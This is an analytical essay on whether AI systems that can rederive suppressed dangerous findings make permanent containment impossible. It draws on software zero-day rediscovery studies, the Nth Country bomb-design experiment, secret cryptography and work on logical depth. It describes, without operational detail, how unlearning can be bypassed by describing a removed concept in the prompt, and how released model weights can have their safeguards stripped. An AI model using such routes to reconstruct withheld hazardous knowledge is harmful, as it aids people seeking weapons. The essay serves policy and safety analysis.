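# Whether AI That Can Rederive Dangerous Results Makes Permanent Containment Impossible

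## What containing knowledge means, and how rederivation threatens it

Containing knowledge means keeping a finding from everyone outside a permitted group. Governments do this with weapon designs and companies with trade secrets. Scientists have also withheld their own work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) traces nuclear secrecy to physicists rather than generals. Leo Szilard was perhaps the first of these physicists to hold back a paper, in February 1940, before the US government began to demand secrecy in return for the infrastructure it supplied.

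Most containment is meant to be temporary. A researcher who finds a software flaw, for example, usually warns the vendor, waits for a fix and then publishes. Permanent containment suits findings that would stay dangerous however long the world had to prepare, such as a cheap way to kill very large numbers of people.

Recent progress in AI has raised doubts about whether permanent containment is possible. A suppressed result is a finding that someone has made and deliberately keeps from the public. Rederivation means reaching that result independently, without a leak, a theft or a copy. If a dangerous suppressed result follows entirely from public science, an AI system that reasons well enough could rederive it, and hiding the original would protect very little.

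The usual term for the danger in true information is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could do harm or help someone do it. Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by what is disclosed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification, because a developer with the right background can work out the details alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public, which saves an adversary from searching through countless less useful ones.

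An idea hazard is already a small case of rederivation, since someone who learns the outline of a result can work out the rest. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others repeat it. Concealment can also give such an existence hint, which reveals that a result exists but not what it is. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is worth pursuing.

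### What secrecy buys

Outsiders can still rediscover a secret result, but they have to spend the years and money that its holders have already spent, and secrecy protects the result only as long as that gap lasts. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on national security and AI, gives the standard case for secrecy, which is that restricting access to sensitive knowledge about weapons of mass destruction lowers the risk that rogue actors acquire such weapons.

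Leaks may limit how far ahead a country can get. Bostrom describes a country that leads in military technology, accepts that its discoveries will leak, and expects to stay ahead by making new ones. He suggests, without measuring the effect, that the rate of leakage may grow with the size of the lead, so that perhaps no country can keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. Faster research would then give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without widening the lead. A temporary lead is still worth having in an arms race, but if a result would let a small group cause a catastrophe, the lead has to last until a defence exists, or indefinitely if no defence is possible.

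The value of secrecy therefore depends on what outsiders could learn without the holder's help. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, built this into a framework for deciding whether to publish research that others might misuse. They use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where a would-be attacker would acquire the knowledge even if the researcher stayed silent. An attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it when a different group publishes. The more likely this is, the less harm the researcher prevents by withholding the work.

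Shevlane and Dafoe restrict one of those three routes, publication by another group. Researchers often say that publishing does no damage because another group will soon publish the same thing. The restriction is that they should leave this argument out of the decision and ask instead what policy they would want the whole field to follow. A laboratory then could not justify releasing a dangerous result by pointing to a careless rival. It would still take into account attackers who can find the result by themselves, because no publication policy affects them.

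On this account, publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. AI would plausibly move both edges of that zone. Some people would leave it at the top because an AI system could help them find the result themselves, so suppressing it would no longer keep it from them. Others would enter at the bottom because the same system could help them apply what they read, so suppression would matter more for them than it did before.

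### Leak, theft and rederivation

A secret can get out through a leak, when someone in the permitted group reveals it, or through a theft, when an outsider takes it. Both require access to someone or something that holds the secret. Security clearances, encrypted storage and background checks all work by controlling that access.

Rederivation needs no such contact. Someone can rederive a result without knowing that the permitted group exists, and the group may never find out. Perfect security at every site that holds the result would not reduce the chance of rederivation by people working without leaked information. A leaked hint makes rederivation easier by telling outsiders where to look.

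US law on nuclear weapons is unusual in covering independent discovery. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even an undergraduate with no access to classified material (Zhang and Henderson, 2025, *AI "Born Secret"?*). Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Ordinary classified information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. In 1979 the government used the doctrine against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written it from public material and interviews, including some with Department of Energy employees, so the case lies somewhere between a leak and a rederivation. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but objected to concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".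 The court granted a preliminary injunction.

Zhang and Henderson think the same law would likely apply to a language model whose output contained nuclear weapons information, even if the model had combined only public sources. The offences they describe, however, concern communicating, receiving or tampering with the information. Such a law can deter people from passing on what they have rederived, but it does not make the derivation harder. It also does not deter a person in another country who has no reason to fear American prosecutors.

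### The argument in four steps

The case against permanent containment has four premises, labeled P1 to P4 to distinguish them from the *public premises* mentioned in P1. Public premises are the published facts, theories, data and methods that a derivation starts from.

1. **P1.** The suppressed result follows from public premises.
2. **P2.** A capable AI system can carry out the derivation.
3. **P3.** The price of the derivation falls until many actors can pay it.
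4. **P4.** At least one of those actors will do it, and will use or release the result.

The conclusion is that no suppression lasts.

P1 is about the result and the scientific literature, so its truth doesn't depend on whether computers exist. It is true if there is at least one derivation route, meaning a set of public premises that together are enough to derive the result, so a holder who blocks the obvious route may have left another open. P1 applies only to derivation-bound knowledge, which can be reached by reasoning and computation, and not to data-bound knowledge, which requires new measurements.

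P2 and P3 are easy to confuse. A derivation that one laboratory can complete once, at enormous expense, satisfies P2, but few people would know the secret. The derivation threatens containment when a small group can afford it.

P4 depends on how many actors there are. If each actor able to pay has a 1% chance of deriving and releasing the result, the chance that at least one does so is about 63% with 100 actors and over 99.99% with 1,000. This assumes that the actors decide independently. If they all rent the same few AI systems, and those systems all refuse, adding actors barely raises the chance.

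Strictly, containment has failed as soon as anyone outside the permitted group knows the result, whatever that person does with it. Under the second half of P4, that private failure becomes public. This matters because if a thousand people each rederived something terrible and told nobody, the world would be about as safe as before.

In the strong version of the argument, permanent containment is impossible because every suppressed result eventually gets out, while in the weak version AI shortens the time results stay secret. The weak version requires only that AI raises the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone outside the permitted group finds the result. If the rate is a constant *r*, the chance that a secret survives *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. A secret has even odds of lasting about 69 years at a rate of 1%, but about six and a half years at 10%.

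The strong version requires a secret's chance of survival to fall to zero, which any constant rate above zero will eventually cause, with or without AI. A secret has a real chance of lasting forever only if the yearly rate shrinks fast enough that the rates for all future years add up to a finite sum. That could happen if people lost interest in the field or governments shut the research down. AI supports the strong version by giving a reason to expect that the rate will not fade, because it lets people work out even neglected questions with little effort. The strong version also covers every suppressed result, so one lasting exception would refute it, while the weak version could still hold despite many.

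### Who has made the argument

The oldest related argument, the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), does not depend on AI. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasoned that short-term choices about research affect the order of discoveries more than the eventual list. He argued that a capability nobody pursues will arrive by an indirect route, or general progress will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. P3 applies the same reasoning to prices.

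Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so hard to develop that even unlimited effort would never achieve it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even if research in general continued. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, so someone who accepts it can still expect research to stop before every capability is obtained. And obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

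The conjecture does not specify who obtains the capability, which matters for containment. The people who hold a suppressed result often already have whatever capability it gives, so the conjecture could be true even if no one else ever obtained it. The AI argument therefore needs P3 and P4 to show that the result would spread to others.

Writers with different purposes have each stated parts of the argument about AI. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes, but opposes, the claim that a superintelligence could gain knowledge by reasoning from existing knowledge and data, without new experiments. It attributes a similar argument to Bostrom's 2014 book, that a superintelligence could infer so much from little evidence that withholding information would not reliably limit its power. This is a strong form of P2. However,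 it concerns keeping knowledge from a machine, whereas containment aims to keep knowledge from people.

The physicist Michael Nielsen comes closer to the conclusion in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. In a passage quoted in interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025), he writes that systems built to seek truth "will inevitably uncover closely-adjacent dangerous truths". He adds that some of those truths might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or might never have been found. Nielsen is writing about discovery in general, including results that nobody can suppress because nobody has found them yet. If he is right about those, suppressed results should be even easier to find, because at least one person has already shown that they can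 be discovered.

An essay in the magazine *Fast Company* deals with hidden knowledge more directly. Briefly's digest of it, *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, opens with John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in the 1970s, then claims that language models can now do the same "only faster, broader, at scale". The example and the claim together cover P1, P2 and part of P3. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) addresses permanence, raising the concern that AI scientists that produce new knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible.

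P2 also has some early experimental support. In 2024 Treutlein, Choi and colleagues considered the proposal to remove dangerous knowledge from training text, and asked whether a model could infer what was missing. They trained GPT-3.5 further on pairs of numbers, each pair giving an input to an unknown function and its output. The model could then write the function as code and invert it. The functions were as simple as adding 14, far simpler than a suppressed scientific result, but the model had stated a rule after seeing only examples of it.

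### What each reply denies

Those who think containment can survive disagree about which premise fails. One reply is that science needs experiments, which denies P1 for any result that depends on unpublished measurements. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. The example is weaker than it looks, because the prediction was correct and a reckless actor might not wait for confirmation. A better example is Castle Bravo, the 1954 American thermonuclear test that Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?*. Its designers were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject, but they expected a yield of 6 megatons and learned of their error only when the test produced 15.

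If the result follows from public science, the holders could try to make P1 false through a policy of keeping some of that science from becoming public. They would have to withhold at least one prerequisite on every derivation route.

The objection that rederivation takes too much computation could challenge either P2 or P3. If no feasible computer could finish the derivation, P2 is false. If a few rich organisations could finish it but it stayed too expensive for everyone else, P2 would be true and P3 false.

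The word "use" in P4 is open to challenge because using a dangerous result can require practical skill and scarce materials. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025) predicts that nuclear weapons designed by language models won't be a problem soon, or perhaps ever, because a builder would still need fissile material, which is somewhere between difficult and impossible to get. Shevlane and Dafoe raise the general question of how much further investment and complementary knowledge an attacker would need. This reply is compatible with the argument's conclusion, since the design would no longer be contained even if few people could do anything with it. The reply offers little reassurance about hazards that require only ordinary materials.

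Restricted models are AI systems that their developers deliberately keep from learning, deriving or revealing certain knowledge. They could make P2 false of every system the public can reach, even if a more capable one existed under guard. This reply fails if P2 is true of even one available system. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that once the parameters of a model capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction are public, nobody can take them back, and anyone with a copy can try to strip out its safeguards.

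## How often suppressed results are found again

The rediscovery rate determines whether AI ends permanent containment or only shortens the time a result stays contained. People were independently rediscovering each other's secrets long before AI could help them. Software security has the best figures because the field produces thousands of similar secrets and outsiders' discoveries leave dated records. Weapons science and cryptography have only a handful of well-documented cases, but those are closer to the results a government might want to contain permanently.

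### The arithmetic of permanence

A single yearly chance is enough to describe a rediscovery rate that never changes. For a rate that rises or falls, it is easier to treat rediscovery as a continuous risk. Let *r*(*t*) be the rate, at time *t*, at which outsiders find results that are still secret. The chance that a secret survives until time *T* is then

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *r*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral is the total risk from the start to *T*. If it levels off at *R* as *T* grows, a share e^(−*R*) of such secrets will last forever.

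*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, gives a rate to try in the formula. It uses data from a private group that finds software flaws and writes exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into or disrupt a system. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all of which relied on zero-day flaws, meaning flaws for which nobody had yet released a fix. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile.

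A yearly chance of 5.76% corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.059. If that rate stayed constant, outsiders would find half of the secrets in about 12 years, and about 5% would still be hidden after 50. At ten times the rate, they would find half in about 14 months. (They would find about 45% in the first year, not 57.6%, because each discovery leaves fewer secrets to find.)

If the rediscovery rate starts at 0.059 but shrinks continuously at 10% a year, the total risk over all time is 0.059 ÷ 0.1, or about 0.59, so about 55% of the secrets last for ever. If the rate starts ten times higher and shrinks at the same speed, only about 0.3% do. From that higher start, the rate would have to fall by about 57% every year for half of the secrets to last for ever. A large jump in the ability to rederive results could therefore expose nearly everything, even if interest in the subject faded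 afterwards.

Even if the rate of rediscovery approaches zero, it can fall too slowly to keep any result secret for ever. If it starts at 0.059 per year and falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*), with *t* in years, the cumulative risk grows without limit and every secret eventually gets out, but about half would still be secret after 100,000 years. The strong version of the argument could therefore be true mathematically and make no practical difference, so the rate over the next few decades matters more than its behaviour at infinity.

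### The dispute over software flaws

The 5.76% figure is less reliable than it looks. Ablon and Bogart also ran a survival analysis, a method used in medicine to estimate how long patients live, and found that an average of 6.9 years passed between the group discovering a flaw and its public disclosure. Half of the flaws were disclosed within about 5 years, but at a constant rate of 5.76% a year, that would take 12.

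Part of the conflict comes from the choice of sample. The survival analysis covered 127 exploits and left out several kinds of flaw, including those that software makers had removed by accident while rewriting their code. The yearly figure included such flaws in the stockpile, which lowers the share that outsiders found. It also varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median.

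*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates in a different kind of record, the flaws that people report to software makers. It covered 2,679 flaws in four pieces of software, almost all of them rated high or critical in severity. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when a different person or organisation reported it before the maker published a fix. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 3.5% for OpenSSL (an encryption library), 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

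The estimates differ most over short periods. Outsiders rediscovered 9.5% of the flaws in Chrome and 20.2% of those in Android within three months of the first report, while Ablon and Bogart found a median rate of 0.87% over 90 days.

Herr and colleagues rejected the lower figures because the RAND data came from one private source, other researchers could not check it, and only about 127 flaws over 14 years had the dates needed to measure rediscovery. They also acknowledged that the two studies measured different things. Theirs measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to its maker, while Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a private group was keeping for its own use. People who report flaws for a reward may all look in the same easy places, while a group that wants its exploits to last has a reason to look elsewhere. One researcher told Ablon and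 Bogart that "the most annoying" parts of a program were the ones to search.

Neither study measured how often anyone outside the permitted group finds the secret, which is the rate that matters most for containment. Ablon and Bogart's data would not include a foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. They thought the small overlap between private and public finds might mean that rival private groups' finds also overlap little. But they accepted that the overlap between rival groups could be larger, because they may look for similar flaws with similar methods.

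Herr and colleagues' count also has gaps because it stops when the maker publishes a fix, after which people have little reason to report the flaw again. Incomplete records left other gaps. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for about three years. OpenSSL's records credited only the Google researcher, so one of the best-known rediscoveries in the field is missing from the data.

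Some errors overstated how often flaws are rediscovered. In the first version of their paper, in July 2017, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-day flaws detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. They dropped this from the October revision, saying that nobody outside government knew enough about its stockpile to support a strong claim. They also lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicate reports from the same person or automated tool.

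Small differences between these estimates become very large over the periods that permanent containment would need. The table uses each estimate as a constant rate, which is a rough fit for Herr and colleagues' 12.7% because that figure comes from reporting windows of different lengths.

| Estimate | Half found after | Still secret after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year (5.76%) | 11.7 years | 5% |
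| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 4.8 years | 0.07% |
| Herr and colleagues, all software (12.7%) | 5.1 years | 0.1% |

RAND's lower figure is the better starting point for a result that its holders deliberately hide, although it is probably too low because it omits rediscoveries that were kept quiet. Even at that rate, few secrets would last 50 years. Software flaws are an imperfect guide to scientific results. Many people search the same programs for money, which should push the rate up. But unlike a physical law, a flaw can disappear before anyone else finds it, because the software maker can remove it without anyone noticing that it existed.

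### Bomb designs from public sources

The Nth Country Experiment came closer to a controlled test than most of the historical cases. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, set out to learn whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could produce a credible bomb design. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists could use only unclassified literature, had a single contact at the laboratory for security, and had to put every technical question in writing so that nobody could give them a hint in conversation.

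Two physicists on one-year appointments, D. A. Dobson and D. N. Pipkorn, began the work part-time, and R. W. Selden joined them in March 1965. They completed their design in December 1966. The project took two and a half years but only three person-years of effort. The team repeatedly underestimated how long it would take. In late 1965 they expected to finish in "a month or two", but they needed about another year.

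Two physicists at the laboratory then wrote a critique of the design. Government censors removed the main conclusions before releasing the report, but left in the designers' opinion that the design was credible without a test. In later interviews, team members said the laboratory had told them it would have worked. Nobody built it, so that conclusion is based on expert judgment.

The experiment supports P1 and P2 for human physicists, but some of what the team learned came from outside the public literature. A committee of senior laboratory staff stood in for the support groups a real country would have had, and supplied the results of experiments and some calculations on request. A government could have obtained the same answers by doing the work itself, but someone with only a library and a computer might not have been able to.

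The designers listed two advantages over the scientists of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read two decades of newer physics. But Los Alamos had far more people, including some of the best physicists in the world. Neither of the designers' advantages came from a leak of the design, and anyone else could have used both.

In 1976, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips did a version of this with much less support. He designed a bomb for a student paper under the physicist Freeman Dyson, who agreed to supervise on the condition that he would give Phillips no secret information. Phillips received an A. The paper attracted far more publicity than the Nth Country Experiment, but it is weaker evidence, because a good grade is a much lower standard than a review by working weapon designers. It does suggest that an able student could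 get some of the way alone in a few months.

### Separate routes to the hydrogen bomb

In the Nth Country Experiment, the laboratory chose the participants and controlled what they could learn. The spread of thermonuclear weapons had no such controls. American physicists found a workable design in 1951 and tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage weapon about 3 years after the American test, in November 1955. Britain followed after about 5 years (1957), China after about 15 (June 1967) and France after about 16 (August 1968).

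It is hard to say how many of these were rederivations. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on early American ideas about the hydrogen bomb, and historians still disagree about how much they helped. He could not have passed on the design that worked, because Britain arrested him in early 1950, before the Americans had found it. British scientists had seen some of the early thinking while working at Los Alamos during the war. The Soviet Union helped China with its nuclear programme until about 1960. Some French participants later wrote that a British official had confirmed which of their ideas was right. If so, the last step in France relied on a leaked hint.

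All four countries also knew that the weapon was possible, because the Americans had exploded one. Every country that came later ran large research programmes and did its own tests. According to Frank, the Nth Country designers saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing, though they allowed that further study might change their minds. In the same report they said China might test one within about a year, and it did six months later.

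In these cases, secrecy repeatedly failed against governments that knew what they were looking for and could pay for experiments. The cases are weak evidence about rederivation by reasoning alone, and P3 and P4 require many more actors than five states.

### Secret cryptography

Public-key cryptography is a cleaner example. It lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key, which most experts had assumed was impossible. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret.

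In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman made public a method very close to Cocks's. The lags were six years for the idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier work until 1997. The Americans appear to have had no access to it, and they did not know there was a result to find.

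Differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by tracking how small differences between messages affect the encrypted output, took longer to become public. IBM researchers knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently in Israel and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it 16 years before its publication.

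IBM's secrecy was less complete than GCHQ's because IBM had strengthened a public cipher, DES, against the secret attack, differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted the attack unusually well, and that small changes to its design made it much weaker. IBM's defence had exposed evidence of the attack, and a government that prepared defences against a secret biological or chemical threat could run the same risk.

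The main obstacle to finding either cryptographic result was deriving it, so both are better models for AI rederivation than the hydrogen bomb. They also came out while a new public research community was growing around cryptography. Earlier cryptographic secrets may have lasted much longer because fewer outsiders were looking for them.

### Secrets missing from the record

The historical cases cannot show how often suppressed results are found again, because a rediscovery is recorded only if someone finds the result again and the original holder later admits to having had it. Results that nobody has found again are missing, along with any whose holders destroyed the documents. Dividing known rediscoveries by known secrets would therefore make secrecy look less reliable than it is.

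Silence can also bias the count in the opposite direction. If GCHQ had never spoken about its work, historians would credit Diffie and Hellman with the first discovery, and the list would be missing a failure of containment. A rediscovery also goes uncounted when the second discoverer keeps quiet. Nobody knows which of these omissions is larger.

The rate of rediscovery can be measured by starting with a list of secrets and tracking which ones come out. Ablon and Bogart did this for software flaws, using a list that the holders kept for their own use. Over 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed about 40% of the flaws, and more than half remained unknown to the public. The study can't show whether some secrets would last indefinitely, because 14 years is too short and many of the flaws were only a few years old when the data ended. No comparable list is public for classified science.

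Another difficulty is that some secrets are harder to find than others. Suppose outsiders find half of a stockpile at a constant rate of 0.12 and can never find the other half. The average rate starts at 0.06, close to the RAND figure, and falls towards zero as the easy secrets run out, even though no individual secret becomes harder to find. A falling rate in historical data could come from such a mixture. AI would then matter most if it made it possible to find results that people had no realistic chance of finding.

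Holders of secret software flaws may not know which ones will last longer. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, affected system, whether the program's code was public, and how an attacker would use them. None of these reliably predicted whether a flaw would have a long or short life, though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

### How AI changes the search for flaws

The 2017 studies predate AI systems that can read a program and reason about its weaknesses, so their rates are a baseline for people and older tools. Those tools included ClusterFuzz, which Google uses to test Chrome by feeding the browser junk data until something crashes. Herr and colleagues counted it as a rediscovery when ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher found the same flaw. They reasoned that attackers are more likely to use a tool if it is widely available, and that two parties with the same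 tool can find the same flaw independently.

This should apply more strongly to a capable AI system that thousands of people can rent. Ablon and Bogart noted that researchers using the same techniques could often find the same flaws, even ones that seem deeply buried. People who ask the same model to examine the same program are using nearly the same technique. They would tend to find flaws close together in time, as with Heartbleed, and a flaw that the model cannot detect would stay hidden from all of them. Systems that different developers trained separately would together miss fewer flaws, provided they do not all make the same mistakes.

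AI should also make hints more valuable. Experienced exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they can often find a flaw just from a suggestion that it exists in a particular piece of code, so security researchers avoid discussing their findings even hypothetically. An AI system can follow up far more of these suggestions than a small team can, including vague ones that no person would have time to pursue.

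In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws, had discovered one in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about. The agent had clues from Google's threat analysts, who had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw. Because this is a company's report of its own success, it shows that AI can rediscover a secret flaw when given clues, but not how often it does.

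To measure the change, researchers would need to repeat the RAND study with AI as the outsider. They would take flaws that a private group had held for years, run successive models on the affected programs without clues, and count how many each model found. Using models from several developers would show whether different systems find the same flaws or miss different ones. The test would also have to exclude flaws described in a model's training data, because the model could recall those rather than rediscover them.

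If software flaws were rediscovered more often, defenders would benefit as well as attackers, because the maker of a program can run the same AI models and fix what they find before an attacker uses it. When a dangerous result has no fix, rediscovery by someone with good intentions gives no such protection and adds one more party who has to keep the secret.

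## Knowledge that follows from public premises and knowledge that needs new data

A flaw in a program is derivation-bound knowledge, because anyone who has the code has, in principle, everything needed to find it. Theory can only estimate the melting point of a new alloy, so that knowledge is data-bound, and someone eventually has to make the alloy and heat it.

More exactly, a finding is derivation-bound if a reasoner who knew every public premise and never made a mistake would be practically certain of it. It is data-bound if that reasoner would still take at least one rival answer seriously. New publications add premises, so one published measurement can make a data-bound finding derivation-bound. The finding then stays derivation-bound for as long as copies of the publication survive.

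Most findings follow partly from public premises and partly from data. An engineer can work out a lot about a new aircraft wing from the public equations of airflow, but practical models of turbulence contain constants fitted to measurements. An outsider trying to rederive the design could calculate some parts and would have to measure or look up the rest. P1, the premise that a suppressed result follows from public premises, is therefore usually true of some parts of a result and false of others, and the important question is whether the outsider needs the missing parts.

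### The orbit of Mercury

Mercury moves around the Sun in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse closest to the Sun, the perihelion, creeps slowly forward. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement. Nineteenth-century astronomers found a small remainder that Newton's theory of gravity could not explain. Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, gives an extra advance in each orbit, measured in radians, of

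Δφ = 24π³*a*² ÷ (*c*²*T*²(1 − *e*²))

Here *a* is half the length of the ellipse, *T* is the time Mercury takes to orbit the Sun once, *e* measures how stretched the ellipse is, and *c* is the speed of light. The formula follows from the theory's equations by mathematics alone. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) treats this calculation as a logical task that anyone with the equations can check.

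The formula needs four numbers that the theory does not supply and that astronomers and physicists had to measure: about 57.9 million kilometres for *a*, 88 days for *T*, 0.206 for *e*, and 300,000 kilometres per second for *c*. With these values the extra advance is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or 43 arcseconds per century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Someone with the equations but no measurements could work out that the ellipse turns forward, and faster for planets closer to the Sun, but could not get the figure of 43. A 10% error in the size of the orbit would change the answer by about 20%.

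The remainder that the theory had to match also came from measurement, and its accepted value changed. Urbain Le Verrier put it at 38 arcseconds per century in 1859, and Simon Newcomb revised it to 43 in 1882. A physicist who had general relativity in 1870 would have derived the right answer and found that it disagreed with the accepted one. By 1915 all of these measurements were public, so anyone who also had Einstein's equations could derive the result without new observations, although it depended on a very long record of earlier ones.

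### Perfect reasoners and real ones

Philosophers call an idealised reasoner "logically omniscient" if it knows everything that follows from what it already knows. Given the axioms of a subject, such a reasoner would know every theorem that follows from them, so hiding a theorem from it would have no effect. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. A logically omniscient reader would know both primes on seeing the product, and would know them just as quickly if the number had a thousand digits. Much of modern encryption is safe only because real readers can't quickly find the prime factors of such large numbers.

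Real reasoners need time and computation for every step. Zahavy writes that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations of general relativity in 1912–13, but rejected their candidate because they wrongly thought it disagreed with Newton's theory when gravity is weak. Einstein needed two more years to reach the right equations. A logically omniscient physicist would have lost no time, because the mistake was in the reasoning and not in the data. In *Computation and Civilization*, Charles Bennett (2013), a physicist at IBM, called it "the irony of inscrutability" to have information but too little computing ability to use it.

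Bennett had earlier proposed a way to measure the value of a result to someone who could, in principle, work it out alone. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey of the mathematics involved, quotes his reasoning. He put the value of a message in "the amount of mathematical or other work plausibly done by its originator", which the receiver does not have to repeat. This value lies in the message's "buried redundancy", the parts the receiver could have figured out only with considerable effort, rather than in the parts nobody could predict or in obvious repetition. In the terms used here, the unpredictable parts are data-bound, while the buried redundancy is derivation-bound and hard to derive.

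Bennett's measure, logical depth, is the time a standard computer needs to produce an object from an algorithmically random program, meaning one that can't be made meaningfully shorter. His 1988 abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), lists a sequence of zeros and a random sequence as trivial objects, and the digits of π as an object that takes real computation to produce. A random password is therefore shallow, however valuable it is, because no one can work it out by reasoning.

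Bennett also proved a "slow-growth law", which states that no process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with small probability. If a suppressed result is truly deep relative to the public literature, an AI system has to repeat the computation, and its only advantage is faster or cheaper machines. This gives limited reassurance, because nobody has a general method for proving that a particular finding is deep, so its holders may have missed a shortcut. Depth also measures only the time needed to run the best short program, not the time needed to find it. In science, finding it often takes longer, and AI might shorten that step the most.

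In 1985 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff arrived at a related idea by asking how much a person learns from a proof beyond the fact that the claim is true. They defined a message as conveying knowledge if it lets the receiver compute something they could not feasibly compute before. Telling someone the sum of two small numbers conveys no knowledge by this definition, but telling them the prime factors of a huge number conveys a great deal, even though the number already determines its factors.

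The definition led to zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a listener that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Such a proof can show that somebody has a secret result without helping anyone to reconstruct it directly, but it is still an existence hint. By the same definition, cheaper computation means that fewer people would learn anything from a leak. (In the formal theory "feasible" refers to how the work grows as the problem gets larger, so faster machines do not change the classification. In practice, what people can afford matters more.)

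### Versions for language models

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) divides a language model's knowledge into axioms, which are given facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In its example, the axioms are Ear, Eye, Tail, Big, Striped and Gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a Cat. A Cat that is big and striped is a Tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a Zebra.

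Suppose a developer forbids all knowledge of tigers and uses unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Even if the unlearning works perfectly, the model must keep the axioms Big and Striped for zebras, and Ear, Eye and Tail for cats. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt, perhaps under another name, and the model can reason about it. The developer could prevent this only by removing an axiom, which would also prevent some permitted use.

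The example shows that deleting a conclusion leaves its premises intact. But the user in the example already knows what a tiger is, so it does not show that a model would find the conclusion again without help. A model working alone would have to choose the right combination of axioms and recognise that it matters. Six axioms allow only 63 combinations, which a computer could list immediately. With 10,000 axioms, there are more than 800 million billion combinations of five, and almost all of them describe nothing of interest. *UnUnlearning* makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment on how well models search such a space.

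*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) draws a similar distinction to explain why language models make things up. It separates systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as the fact that 572 is less than 120,523, from arbitrary facts, which don't, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and correctly answer sums it has never seen, but it can only guess what the person had for lunch if that fact is missing from its training data.

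Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match how often statements really occur, must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The reasoning goes back to a 1950s method for estimating how many species a naturalist has not yet seen. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. Likewise, if half of all posts about people's lunches appear once, about half of what such a model generates about lunches will be false.

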